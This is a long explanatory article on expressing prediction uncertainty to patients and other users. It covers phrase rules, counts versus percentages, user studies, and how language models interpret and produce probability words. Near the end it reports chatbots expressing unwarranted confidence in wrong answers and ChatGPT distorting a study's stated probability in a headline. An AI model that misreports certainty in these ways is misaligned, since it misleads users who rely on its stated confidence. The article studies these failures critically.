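The resulting rule matched people's choices 72% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four phrases. But the researchers tested the rule on the same answers they had used to set the boundaries between phrases, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. They doubted that a more complicated rule would do much better, because people differ in how they use the phrases. They advised that any real system should be able to show the underlying numbers.

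The rule is less convincing for small risks. If the researchers drew the pairs evenly, only about seven of the 747 had both probabilities at 10% or below. The participants also judged abstract events, not illnesses. Under the rule, a fall from the 10% base rate of heart disease to the 5% in the man's leaf would be "a little less likely", although it halves the risk. The risk can fall by at most ten percentage points from that base rate, so even a treatment that prevented every case would make the disease only "somewhat less likely".

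### Filling a template from a decision tree

Maruf and colleagues used this rule to explain decision trees. After a small pilot study, they merged "somewhat" and "quite a bit" into plain "more likely" and "less likely", which left six phrases. They called a rise of up to about 9 points "a little more likely", a rise of 9 to 32 points "more likely", and a larger rise "a great deal more likely".

The decision-tree explanations also use the phrases for different kinds of comparison. The MITRE staff judged a single event whose probability changed, while the explanations compare one group with everybody, or two outcomes within a group. Using the same boundaries seems reasonable, but the 72% agreement does not apply to these comparisons.

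One approach starts its explanations from what a single fact about a case might lead somebody to expect. In one example, a child is in good health, the parents have ordinary jobs, and the family's social situation is "somewhat problematic". The child's current childcare is "critical", meaning that the family cannot look after the child and earlier care was less than adequate. A decision tree trained on 10,104 applications to a childcare centre predicts that this child will go on the waiting list. The other possible outcomes are priority acceptance and rejection.

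The program produces its explanation as follows:

1. It finds the base rate. The centre wait-listed 3,414 of the 10,104 children, or 34%.
2. It finds the same share among children who have one feature in common with this child. Of those with critical childcare, 19% went on the waiting list.
3. It turns the difference into a phrase. Starting from 34%, "a little less likely" extends down to about 27%, and "a great deal less likely" begins at about 9%. The phrase for 19% is therefore "less likely".
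4. It checks that the feature supports an expectation. Of the children with critical childcare, 81% did not go on the waiting list, so a reader could reasonably expect the same of this child.
5. It compares the expectation with the tree's prediction. They conflict, so the explanation needs to address the conflict.
6. It fills a template with the feature, the phrase, the outcome and the two percentages.

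According to the first sentence of the result, one might expect children with critical childcare to be "less likely than applicants overall to get Wait listed (19% vs 34%)". The second sentence begins with "However", lists the child's other three circumstances, and describes children with critical childcare who share them as "almost certain" to be wait-listed, with "close to 100%" in brackets.

The usual pattern fails here because the tree predicts priority acceptance for a healthy child with critical childcare only if the parents' employment is difficult or the social situation is "problematic". Neither is true for this child, so the lack of childcare is not enough for the tree to predict priority acceptance.

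If several features conflict with the prediction, the program picks the one with the strongest phrase and breaks ties by the size of the difference. It also has templates for other kinds of conflict, including one for when a feature points to a specific other outcome. For instance, children with good childcare are "a great deal more likely" to be wait-listed than to get priority (54% vs 11%), but one such child gets priority because the parents have challenging jobs and the child's health is only average.

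In another case, the prediction is what a reader would expect from a particular feature, but the tree doesn't use that feature to make it. Children whose parents have challenging jobs get priority more often than applicants overall (46% vs 32%). For a healthy child with "very critical" childcare, however, the tree doesn't use the parents' jobs. The system then uses a template to explain that employment has no effect in this situation.

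The program uses a similar method to answer "Why not low risk?" for heart-disease patients. It follows the patient's path through the tree and finds the question at which the probability of low risk falls most. For one man aged 57.8, that probability was about 60% until the question about total cholesterol and 0 after it, so the explanation gives his high cholesterol as the reason. The tree was trained with a correction for the rarity of heart disease, so the 60% may not be the actual share of similar men who stayed healthy.

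The comparisons in these templates are easy to check because the two percentages appear beside the phrase, but the final claim is weaker. Maruf and colleagues also trained a tree to predict which customers would leave a telecommunications company, and it was right for 80% of the test customers. Yet all five sample explanations for that tree end with "almost certain" and "close to 100%". These phrases may be accurate for some leaves but cannot be accurate for the average prediction. None of the templates has a slot for the leaf size, so a reader could not tell whether "almost certain" was based on ten customers or a thousand.

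### Phrases for the strength of evidence

Some systems describe how strongly a feature supports a prediction. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, explain the predictions of logistic regression, a type of model that adds up a contribution from each feature. According to Maruf and colleagues, the approach compares a feature's expected effect with its actual effect and uses vague language to convey the strength of the evidence.

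In logistic regression, the contributions are changes in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) use the same unit for Bayesian networks, or belief networks, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, and publish their cut points. Their program traces how evidence spreads through the network and attaches an adverb to each step. In one example, an abnormal X-ray in a patient without tuberculosis makes lung cancer "strongly more likely".

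The last column below shows what the smallest change in each category would do to a 10% risk, if the logarithms are natural ones.

| Change in log-odds | Adverb | A 10% risk rises to at least |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Certainly | 99.96% |
| 1 to 10 | Strongly | 23% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Moderately | 15% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Weakly | 11% |
| Below 0.1 | Tenuously | 10% |

This odds rule treats small risks very differently from a fixed-difference rule. A rise from 1% to 5% is "strongly more likely" here but only "a little more likely" under Elsaesser and Henrion's rule. A fall from 10% to 5% is "moderately" less likely here, rather than "a little". For diseases that most people never get, the odds rule is probably closer to what doctors care about, since a fivefold risk may justify a test. But the MITRE experiment is the only evidence of how people use such phrases, and its results favoured using differences.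 "Strongly" is also far too broad, because it describes both a rise from 10% to 23% and a rise from 10% to 99%.

Readers could easily mistake "strongly more likely" for "likely". If cholesterol raises a patient's risk from 3% to 8%, heart disease becomes "strongly more likely" by this rule, but the patient will probably never get it. A template that prints the adverb should also print the resulting probability.

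The numbers used to choose the adverbs are also approximate. When Sevilla and colleagues compared their method with a standard algorithm on seven networks, the probabilities differed by 7 to 14 points on average, an error that could easily change "weakly" to "strongly". The two methods still ranked the probabilities in much the same order.

### From words to numbers and back

Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022), in *CLUES*, needed a rule that works in the opposite direction. CLUES is a set of tasks for testing whether a model can learn to classify things from written explanations instead of examples. About half of the explanations that people wrote for its real-world tasks contained quantifiers such as "most" or "usually". For the artificial tasks, the researchers gave each quantifier a fixed probability:

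| Probability | Quantifiers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never |
| 0.10 | Seldom, rarely |
| 0.20 | Occasionally |
| 0.30 | Frequently, sometimes |
| 0.50 | Often |
| 0.70 | Likely, usually, typically, generally, normally |
| 0.95 | Definitely, always, certainly |

The program uses these values to create data. Given the rule that an animal with two hands "is usually foo" (an invented species), it has a 30% chance of changing the label that the rule would assign. The explanation is therefore usually but not always true, as in real life.

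This works well for making test data, but the table would be a poor rule for choosing phrases. In the small invented leaf, 17 of 19 people (89.5%) stayed free of heart disease. The nearest value in the table is 0.95, for "always", so a program that picked the nearest word could tell a patient that people like them "always" stay free of heart disease, when two of the 19 developed it. The table also puts "often" at 0.50 and "frequently" at 0.30, although most people would probably treat them as synonyms.

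A system may need different tables for interpreting probability words and for printing them. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning*, which describes another early system for explaining belief networks, points out that people allow a phrase a wider range of probabilities when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves. A program should therefore assume a broad range when it interprets an expert's "likely" and keep to a narrower one when it prints the word.

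A recent system bases the probability range for each phrase on how readers interpret it. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema and colleagues (2025) train language models to add phrases that match the models' confidence. A program estimates the confidence in a statement by checking it against other answers from the same model. It then finds the matching phrase in a table based on the average interpretations that Vogel and colleagues collected, and places the phrase inside the sentence or after it. Because the number determines the phrase, a developer can inspect and correct the table. Phrase choices are harder to inspect and correct when a language model chooses its own words.

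### One leaf, three words

On ICD 203's scale, an 89.5% chance of staying healthy is "very likely", so both invented leaves, one with 19 people and the other with 1,519, get that phrase. The large leaf's interval, 88% to 91%, lies entirely within the range for "very likely", but the small leaf's interval, 69% to 97%, extends from "likely" through "very likely" to "almost certain".

A program can work out how probable it is that each word is the right one. If every true rate was equally plausible before anybody saw the records, the standard calculation gives these results:

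| Phrase | Range | Small leaf | Large leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 21% | Practically 0% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 72% | Practically 100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 7% | Practically 0% |

"Very likely" is still the best single phrase for the small leaf, but the chance that it is wrong is more than one in four. A developer could reasonably print it anyway if another sentence states how few records the leaf has.

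The program could also print every phrase that the interval touches, as in "likely to almost certain". This is accurate but clumsy, and it gives "almost certain" as much prominence as "very likely", although "almost certain" is about a tenth as probable.

A third possibility is to print a single probability word only if it has a minimum probability, such as 90%, of being right. The large leaf would meet that minimum but the small one would not, so for the small leaf the program could print "at least likely", which has a 99.9% probability of being right. But patients may think "at least likely" means a worse prognosis than "very likely", even though the estimate is the same and only the evidence is weaker.

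Or the program could ignore the patient's answer to the last question in the tree and use a larger group that includes the records from the neighbouring leaf. The confidence interval would probably then span fewer probability words, but the estimate would be less specific to the patient.

A second phrase could express how certain the estimate is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave language models 100 simulated estimates of one risk and had them choose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven phrases from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers could check the likelihood terms against published ranges. For the certainty phrases, they could check only whether more data led to a more certain phrase, because nobody has established how many records make a prediction "highly certain". A fixed rule could also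 choose both phrases, using a leaf's frequency and size, but its developer would have to invent the boundaries between the certainty phrases.

### The step between 79% and 81%

On ICD 203's scale, a 79% chance of staying healthy is "likely" and an 81% chance is "very likely". Going by the averages from the health studies, readers would take the first to mean 72% and the second 84%, so a difference of two points becomes one of 12. The scale also hides much larger differences, since 56% and 79% are both "likely".

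In a leaf of 19 people, the frequency cannot be 79.5% or 81%. It is 79% if 15 people stayed healthy and 84% if 16 did, so one person's outcome decides the word. The intervals for these two frequencies, 57% to 91% and 62% to 94%, overlap almost completely. Comparative phrases have the same problem. In the childcare example, a group would be "a little less likely" than average to go on the waiting list if 27% of its members did, and "less likely" if 26% did.

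Some differences are too small to justify a comparison. Elsaesser and Henrion left out "equally likely", so their rule must always choose between more and less likely. At 89.5%, people in the small leaf are half a point below the 90% base rate, and the rule would produce "a little less likely" to stay healthy than people in general. Over the leaf's interval, the six-phrase version could return anything from "less likely" to "a little more likely". A program should print a comparison only if the whole interval lies on one side of the base rate.

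A program can make the jump at a boundary smaller, though moving the boundary does not remove it. The program could print "likely to very likely" for anything between 78% and 82%, which creates two boundaries with a smaller step at each. If patients return to the tool after it has been retrained, the program could keep the old word until the estimate has moved several points past the boundary. Patients would then see fewer meaningless changes, but two people with the same 81% estimate might get different words because their earlier estimates were on different sides of the boundary. Printing the number beside the word is simpler, since readers can see how close "likely (79%)" and "very likely (81%)" are.

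A scale without boundaries avoids the jump. In *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, Witteman and Renooij (2002) report on two cancer specialists who had to estimate about 4,000 probabilities using the scale that places each of seven Dutch expressions near a point on a line. For 80% of the probabilities, the specialists put their mark between the labelled points. A patient's screen could show a similar line with a mark at 79% or 81% and a bar around the mark for the interval. The bar for the small leaf would stretch past several words, while the bar for the large leaf would be barely wider than the mark.

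The words on such a line may affect people's confidence more than their accuracy. Witteman and Renooij also had 107 students estimate probabilities such as the chance that two people in a group of 20 share a birthday. Students whose line had both words and numbers were significantly more certain of their answers than those whose line had only numbers, but no more accurate.

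## How do people respond to predictions explained this way?

Suppose the woman of 70 reads that the AI puts her at low risk of heart disease, and that 18 of 19 people like her stayed healthy. She may or may not understand this well enough to say how large her risk is and how firmly the data support the figure. She may like the sentence better than one without numbers. She may also accept the prediction and skip a check-up, but the prediction may be wrong, and then she would be better off not accepting it.

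A study of explanations can measure whether people understand them, like them, accept the predictions, or accept only the predictions that are right. A good result on one of these measures is little evidence of a good result on the others. A phrase that persuaded everybody to accept every prediction would score very well on acceptance, but it would harm the people whom the tree wrongly labels "low risk". For a medical tool, the most important measure is whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones. It is also the hardest to measure, because researchers need real predictions with known outcomes.

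### An AI in a retirement village

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, compared a bare percentage with a count of similar cases. They recruited 101 people online and kept the 86 who gave reliable answers. The participants imagined a retirement village that had bought an AI to predict which residents were at risk of coronary heart disease. They then judged four residents in random order:

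1. They read a description, such as that of a 76-year-old woman who smokes 10 cigarettes a day, and guessed whether she was at risk.
2. They saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation based on a decision tree, and rated how likely they were to accept it, from 1 to 7.
3. They saw how certain the AI was and rated the prediction again.

One group of 29 people saw only the model's confidence, for example "the AI is 90% confident". A second group of 28 saw the same percentage followed by the record behind it, for example that out of 200 residents like this one, the AI had correctly predicted that 180 (90%) were at risk. The remaining 29 people saw both versions, always with the bare percentage first. The confidence was either 90% or 65%, and the number of similar residents was either 200 or 20.

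The table shows how much the average acceptance rating changed between steps 2 and 3.

| What people saw | 90% confident | 65% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage only | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| Percentage and counts | +0.57 | −0.38 |
| Both versions: after the percentage | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Both versions: after the counts | +0.64 | −0.33 |

High confidence raised acceptance and low confidence reduced it, whichever version people saw. Zukerman and Maruf suggest that people may become more willing to accept a prediction only when its confidence is high. Another possibility is that people who see no number assume the AI is fairly reliable, perhaps right 80% of the time. A figure of 65% would then be lower than they expected, and 90% would be higher. If so, leaving out the confidence would lead people to trust a tool's weakest predictions too much.

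These changes are small compared with the effect of what people already thought. In the groups that saw only one version, the average rating at step 2 was 5.85 when the AI agreed with the participant's own guess and 4.00 when it disagreed. People were also more willing to accept that a resident was at risk (5.57) than that a resident was not (3.99).

Among people who saw both versions, the extra information brought the ratings slightly closer together. Acceptance rose by 0.32 when the AI had disagreed with the participant and fell by 0.27 when it had agreed. Part of this may be due to the scale, since people who had already answered 6 or 7 had little room to go higher.

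The counts made little difference to average acceptance, which was practically equal in the two groups that saw only one version. People who saw both versions gave slightly higher ratings after seeing the counts, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Participants' skill with numbers had no significant effect either, although they rated their own skill, and rated it fairly high.

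### Do people notice how many cases there are?

The 28 people who saw only the version with counts seemed to care about the number of similar residents. Their acceptance rose by 0.43 on average when the group had 200 residents and fell by 0.23 when it had 20. This gives some support for telling patients about leaf size, but among people who had already seen the bare percentage, acceptance rose by 0.26 for the group of 200 and 0.05 for the group of 20, and the difference was not significant.

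The order could explain this, because somebody who has just adjusted to "90% confident" may see little reason to adjust again when the same 90% is repeated with a count. However, the result from the first group may not be due to group size. Two outcomes, two confidence levels and two group sizes make eight combinations, and Zukerman and Maruf used only four to avoid tiring the participants. Their published averages and test statistics are enough to calculate the change in acceptance for each of the four.

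| Prediction and record | Saw only the version with counts | Saw the bare percentage first |
|---|---|---|
| At risk, 180 of 200 | +0.89 | +0.52 |
| Not at risk, 18 of 20 | +0.25 | +0.76 |
| Not at risk, 130 of 200 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| At risk, 13 of 20 | −0.71 | −0.66 |

Whenever the group size changes in this table and the confidence stays the same, the prediction changes too. The gap between +0.89 and +0.25 could therefore mean either that 200 cases are more convincing than 20 or that people respond more strongly to a percentage when the news is bad. In the first column, going from 65% to 90% raises acceptance by 1.6 points for "at risk" but by only 0.3 for "not at risk", which fits both explanations equally well.

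The people who saw only percentages judged the same four residents without any group sizes. If their ratings showed the same pattern, group size could not be the cause, but Zukerman and Maruf do not report that comparison. The two columns also differ mainly in the first two rows, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, those differences could easily be due to chance.

The 70-year-old woman's case is close to the second row, with a favourable prediction based on about 20 people. The 50-year-old man's case would be "not at risk, 180 of 200", which is one of the four missing combinations, so the experiment can't show whether people would trust his prediction more than hers.

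The experiment also used invented confidence figures and group sizes. The real tree, trained on Busselton residents over 60, was right for 68.8% of 145 test cases. Calling everybody "not at risk" would have been right for 99 of them, or 68.3%. Confidence figures that matched the tree's results would have averaged about 69%, but the invented ones averaged 77.5%. Because the percentages were unrelated to how often the AI was right, the experiment measures acceptance but not whether people accepted the correct predictions.

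Even an accurate 65% could have misled readers. On average, 28% of these older residents developed heart disease. "65% confident that you are not at risk" implies a 35% risk, which is above that average, but a reader couldn't tell this from the sentence alone.

### What people prefer

The people who saw one version generally liked it. Across all their answers, 82% said it would make the explanation more complete, 79% that it would help them understand the AI's reasoning, and 84% that it would help them decide whether to accept the prediction. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of these questions.

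The 29 people who saw both versions strongly preferred the counts. They gave 116 answers to each question, and the few not shown here were "either" or "none".

| Which version would improve the explanation? | Percentage only | Percentage and counts |
|---|---|---|
| More complete | 14 | 90 |
| More relevant, less misleading or less contradictory | 8 | 83 |
| Better for understanding the AI's reasoning | 17 | 85 |
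| Better for deciding whether to accept the prediction | 10 | 90 |

This is weaker evidence for counts than it seems. The version with counts included everything in the other version and added to it, so people would be expected to find it more complete. A fairer test would compare "the AI is 90% confident" with "the AI was right about 180 of 200 residents like you", leaving the percentage out of the second version.

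The answers about reasoning also suggest that such ratings measure how much people like an explanation more than how well they understand it. Most people said "180 out of 200" would help them understand the AI's reasoning, though it only shows how often the AI was right, not how it reached its prediction. They overwhelmingly preferred the counts, but the counts barely changed how willing they were to accept the predictions.

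Maruf and colleagues collected ratings for their childcare and telecommunications explanations, which contrast the prediction with what a reader might expect. Participants generally rated them at least as highly as basic explanations that only follow the path through the tree. This was true for completeness, understanding the AI's reasoning and encouraging people to act on the prediction. The contrast was most valuable to people who had expected a different outcome.

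That comparison tests the contrast, not the wording, so it can't show whether the probability words added anything to the percentages beside them.

In their second study, Maruf and colleagues gave people a heart-disease prediction and a goal: to understand the prediction, to change it or to keep it. For every goal, the follow-up question people chose most often was which changes would lead to a specific different prediction. They found the answers useful even when their goal was not to change the prediction. A tool should answer that question carefully. If a patient's cholesterol ratio becomes normal, the tree may move the patient to a leaf with a lower risk, but the tree was built only from data on who fell ill, which doesn't show what would have happened if those people had changed.

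### Patients using a real tool

The participants in these studies judged imaginary cases, whereas the IVF tool has real users. Sivaprasad and colleagues analysed 62 feedback responses that these users left between May 2020 and October 2024. Among the patients, 22% had difficulty understanding the results and 15% did not find the presentation user-friendly. None of the 14 healthcare professionals reported either problem, but with so few respondents, the true share who have difficulty could still be around 20%.

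Some comments show confusion that changing the format of the percentage would not fix. The tool draws a graph of the chance of a live birth over up to six cycles of treatment. Some people were unsure whether a "cycle" meant one egg collection or one embryo transfer. One asked why the percentage rises after each cycle. It rises because it covers all the attempts so far. If each cycle had a 30% chance of success, for example, the chance of at least one success in two cycles would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A reader who doesn't know this may take 51% as the chance for the second cycle alone, and could misread "51 in 100" or "about as likely as not" just as easily.

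Apart from display problems, the most common theme was patient characteristics that the tool does not take into account. Some patients had polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition that affects fertility, but the tool had no question about it. A woman in a lesbian relationship pointed out that the question about how long she had been trying to conceive made no sense for her.

Reiter (2025), in *Patients want to know what information an AI model considers*, describes this as the study's most striking finding. In his view, patients want to know whether they can still believe a prediction that leaves out something they consider important. He lists four possible reasons for leaving a feature out:

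- The data show that it makes little difference.
- Other scientific evidence shows that it makes little difference.
- It may matter, but there were too few good records to measure its effect.
- The world has changed since the developers built the model.

Only the lack of records is a matter of statistical confidence, so "based on 113,873 women" doesn't give a patient an answer if the concern is one of the other problems. A patient who reads "19 people like you" may even wonder how those people were like her. Zukerman and Maruf followed "residents like you" with the shared features in brackets: age, blood pressure and level of triglycerides (a fat in the blood). Such a list could show a patient what the comparison leaves out, but Zukerman and Maruf did not test whether it helped.

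Reiter also argues that patients may care less about how a model reasons than about what information it uses. The comments support this, but support from the survey of 11 people with experience of IVF is less clear. None of them asked about the model's reasoning in their own words, but six chose a question about it from a list.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also found that predictions could upset people. One person who had been through seven embryo transfers described how painful it is for those on "the wrong side of the statistics" to hear figures such as an 83% success rate. The ratings of completeness and helpfulness would not measure that reaction.

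### Accepting the right predictions

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without training in skin cancer to judge whether each of 15 photographs showed a harmless mole or cancer. After each answer, participants saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right in 12 cases and wrong in three, which made it possible to test whether participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

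Different participants saw no confidence figure, the model's original percentage, a percentage corrected to better match the AI's record, or counts. The counts were fairly complicated. In one version, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples harmless, and that 51 of those 72 really would be.

Counts were the only format that made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer as its confidence rose. When participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, those who saw counts became 2.5 points less confident in it on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw no figure became 13 points more confident.

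People still switched to wrong answers with every format, in 44% of the possible cases with no figure, 50% with the original percentage, 61% with the corrected one and 57% with counts. Each rate is based on about 20 cases, so the experiment could have missed even a large difference between formats. Participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the AI's help. They would have been right 80% of the time if they had accepted every prediction.

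In this experiment, counts improved people's behaviour, but people who saw counts did not feel they understood the AI's confidence any better than people who saw percentages. In the retirement-village experiment, people thought counts were more helpful but acted much the same.

*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested percentages on a harder task. The 184 participants, who had little or no experience of trading, decided whether to buy or sell stocks and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. An AI predicted whether the price would rise over the next week and gave its confidence, which was either low (12–55%) or high (75–90%). The researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions at each level were wrong, which meant that high-confidence predictions were no more likely to be right than low-confidence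 ones.

Participants still took the confidence seriously. They ranked the price charts as the most helpful information when confidence was low, but ranked the AI's prediction about equally with the charts when it was high. When they saw no explanation, high confidence almost tripled the odds that they would agree with a wrong prediction, but did not make them more likely to agree with a right one.

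Cau and colleagues conclude that some explanations help people place the right amount of trust in a confident AI. When the explanation gave a rule, such as an indicator being above a certain value, agreement with right predictions rose from 39% at low AI confidence to 55% at high confidence. But their regression results imply that agreement with wrong predictions stayed at about 54% or 55%. So people accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones at low confidence, and accepted both about equally at high confidence. Even with the best type of explanation, only 52.5% of decisions at high confidence were correct, close to the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

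People did much better when they could check the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents. Half the verdicts were wrong, and the percentages did not show which ones. Participants could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research.

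| AI verdict | How often people used it |
|---|---|
| Certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 46.5% |
| Right | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 35.7% |

Stated certainty affected what people did, but whether the verdict was correct affected it more. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the certainty in 31%. Some also saw written explanations, which they rated more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict and certainty. Those explanations did not significantly change how often they used correct or incorrect verdicts.

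The certainty figures were confusing. One verdict was that a claim was false "with 31% certainty". Since there were only two possible answers, a reader could reasonably conclude that the claim was 69% likely to be true. People also disagree about what such a percentage measures. When Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*, some took the percentage as the chance that the whole answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was right.

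Patients can't check a heart-disease prediction the way the fact-checkers checked a verdict, and they can't easily learn from experience how accurate such predictions are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether an AI was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice. A patient who gets one prediction about the next ten years has no chance to observe accuracy. The stated figures are almost the only thing to go by, so it matters more that they are reported honestly.

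An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence still rose. They had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always following it.

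### What nobody has compared

The table lists which responses these studies measured for each way of stating a probability.

| Response | Words | Percentages | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, tested with questions | None | IVF tool, 11 people | None |
| Liking | Childcare and telecommunications, with percentages beside the words | Retirement village | Retirement village |
| Acceptance | Childcare and telecommunications, as a rating of whether people would act | Retirement village, moles, stocks, fact-checking | Retirement village, moles |
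| Accepting only right predictions | None | Moles, stocks, fact-checking | Moles |

The largest gap in this research is on probability words. None of these experiments showed people the same model prediction as "very likely", "95%" and "18 of 19" and compared their responses. The closest result comes from research on hedging, or adding expressions of doubt to an AI's answers. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers but no more accurate, so they seem to have rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

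People like counts, and in the experiment with moles they responded to them sensibly, but nobody asked what they took the counts to mean. Someone who reads "18 of 20" and "180 of 200" should give the same best estimate for both and a much wider range for the first. The retirement-village experiment could have tested this if participants had given the lowest and highest risk they thought plausible, which researchers already ask for when they study probability words.

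## Can language models use probability words reliably?

A developer could have a language model write the patient's explanation from a decision tree's output instead of filling in a template. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system of this kind for energy data, in which a language model is given the type of predictive model, its prediction and a ranked list of the features that contributed most, and turns them into text.

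A language model could mislead a patient with the word "unlikely" in several ways. It may use the word for a different probability than the patient has in mind. If the word describes the model's own answer, that answer may be wrong more or less often than the word suggests. If the model is rewriting another program's output, it may replace a correct "very unlikely" with a stronger or weaker phrase.

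Researchers have tested these problems separately, all on models older than the strongest public models of December 2026. Their results are therefore a better guide to which mistakes to look for than to how often today's best models make them.

### Do models read the words as people do?

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, 11 OpenAI models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, two Gemma 4 models, and small models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model rated each expression ten times. The study compared these ratings with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled.

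On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They also gave almost exactly 0 for "impossible", 50 for "even chance" and 100 for "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' estimates also varied more for "possible" than for any other expression, much as people's do.

The models' numbers for most other words were slightly too high. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' averages to about 96, so the models were about five points higher per word. Some of this gap may be due to the age of the human data, which come from studies published by 1990. In Kucharski's 2026 quiz, the averages for these words add up to about 92, which would make the models only two points too high per word.

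Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" will underestimate the risk, because the model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than the patient does. This is true on average, but the gap is only two to five points, and readers differ more from each other, since one may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%. The 14-point gap for "possible" is more concerning.

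### From a number to a word and back

To explain a prediction, a model has to turn a number into a word. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If the model turned 20 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 25, the error was five points. They used 30 numbers per model and repeated both queries five times for each number.

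| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points, and the last three models in the table did worse. Some error is unavoidable because each phrase has to cover more than one number. With k evenly spaced phrases, the smallest possible average error is 25/k, or about 3.6 points for seven phrases. GPT-5.5 did almost as well as a perfectly applied seven-phrase scale.

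However, the test only shows whether a model is consistent. A model that used "likely" for 20% and "unlikely" for 80% in both directions would get a perfect score. The test also provides little evidence about small risks, because only about three of the 30 random numbers would be 10 or lower. An average error of 4.5 points over the whole scale could hide the fact that a model regularly turns a 5% risk into 10%.

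Some models also used different words for the same number. Gemma 4 8B produced about three different phrases in five attempts, while GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same one. Two patients with the same 5% risk could therefore get different words from a small model, whereas a fixed rule would give them the same phrase.

Asking for a reason along with the number usually made each model's answers more stable, but it did not bring them closer to people's answers. It also caused some strange mistakes. In one trial, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. In its written reasoning, the model discussed how rarely the exact text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

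### When the model disagrees with the sentence

The models in that study judged each expression alone. When an expression appears in a sentence, a model's knowledge of the topic can affect how it interprets the expression. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, with 94 people. A typical question described Sonia, who believes it is unlikely to rain today, and asked how probable she thinks rain is.

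When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models matched the group's answers better than the average individual did. The researchers then used statements that were clearly true or false, such as claims about capital cities. This should not have changed the answers, because the question was still about what the speaker believed. But the six best models gave numbers that were on average seven points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People's answers changed much less than the models' did.

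The same problem can affect what a model writes. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, both of which called their finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver of climate change, but it mentioned only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The vaccine headline may be better for public health, but it does not report the study's stated probability.

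Suppose a heart-disease tool uses a decision tree that puts a heavy smoker of 70 in a low-risk leaf because the tree doesn't use smoking status. A language model trained on many texts about smoking may weaken "very unlikely" when it writes the explanation. The patient may well deserve a warning that the tree ignores smoking, but silently changing the word would mix the tree's estimate with the language model's, and nobody could check the result against the tree's training records.

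### Are a model's "likely" answers usually right?

Patients can also ask a chatbot directly. A word such as "likely" then describes the chatbot's own answer, and there is no decision-tree leaf to compare it with.

Chatbots don't always express doubt when they should. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses. Ulmer and colleagues also analysed five commercial models. In some cases, the models' expressions of confidence and doubt perfectly matched whether their answers were correct. In others, the models expressed confidence in wrong answers or doubt about correct ones.

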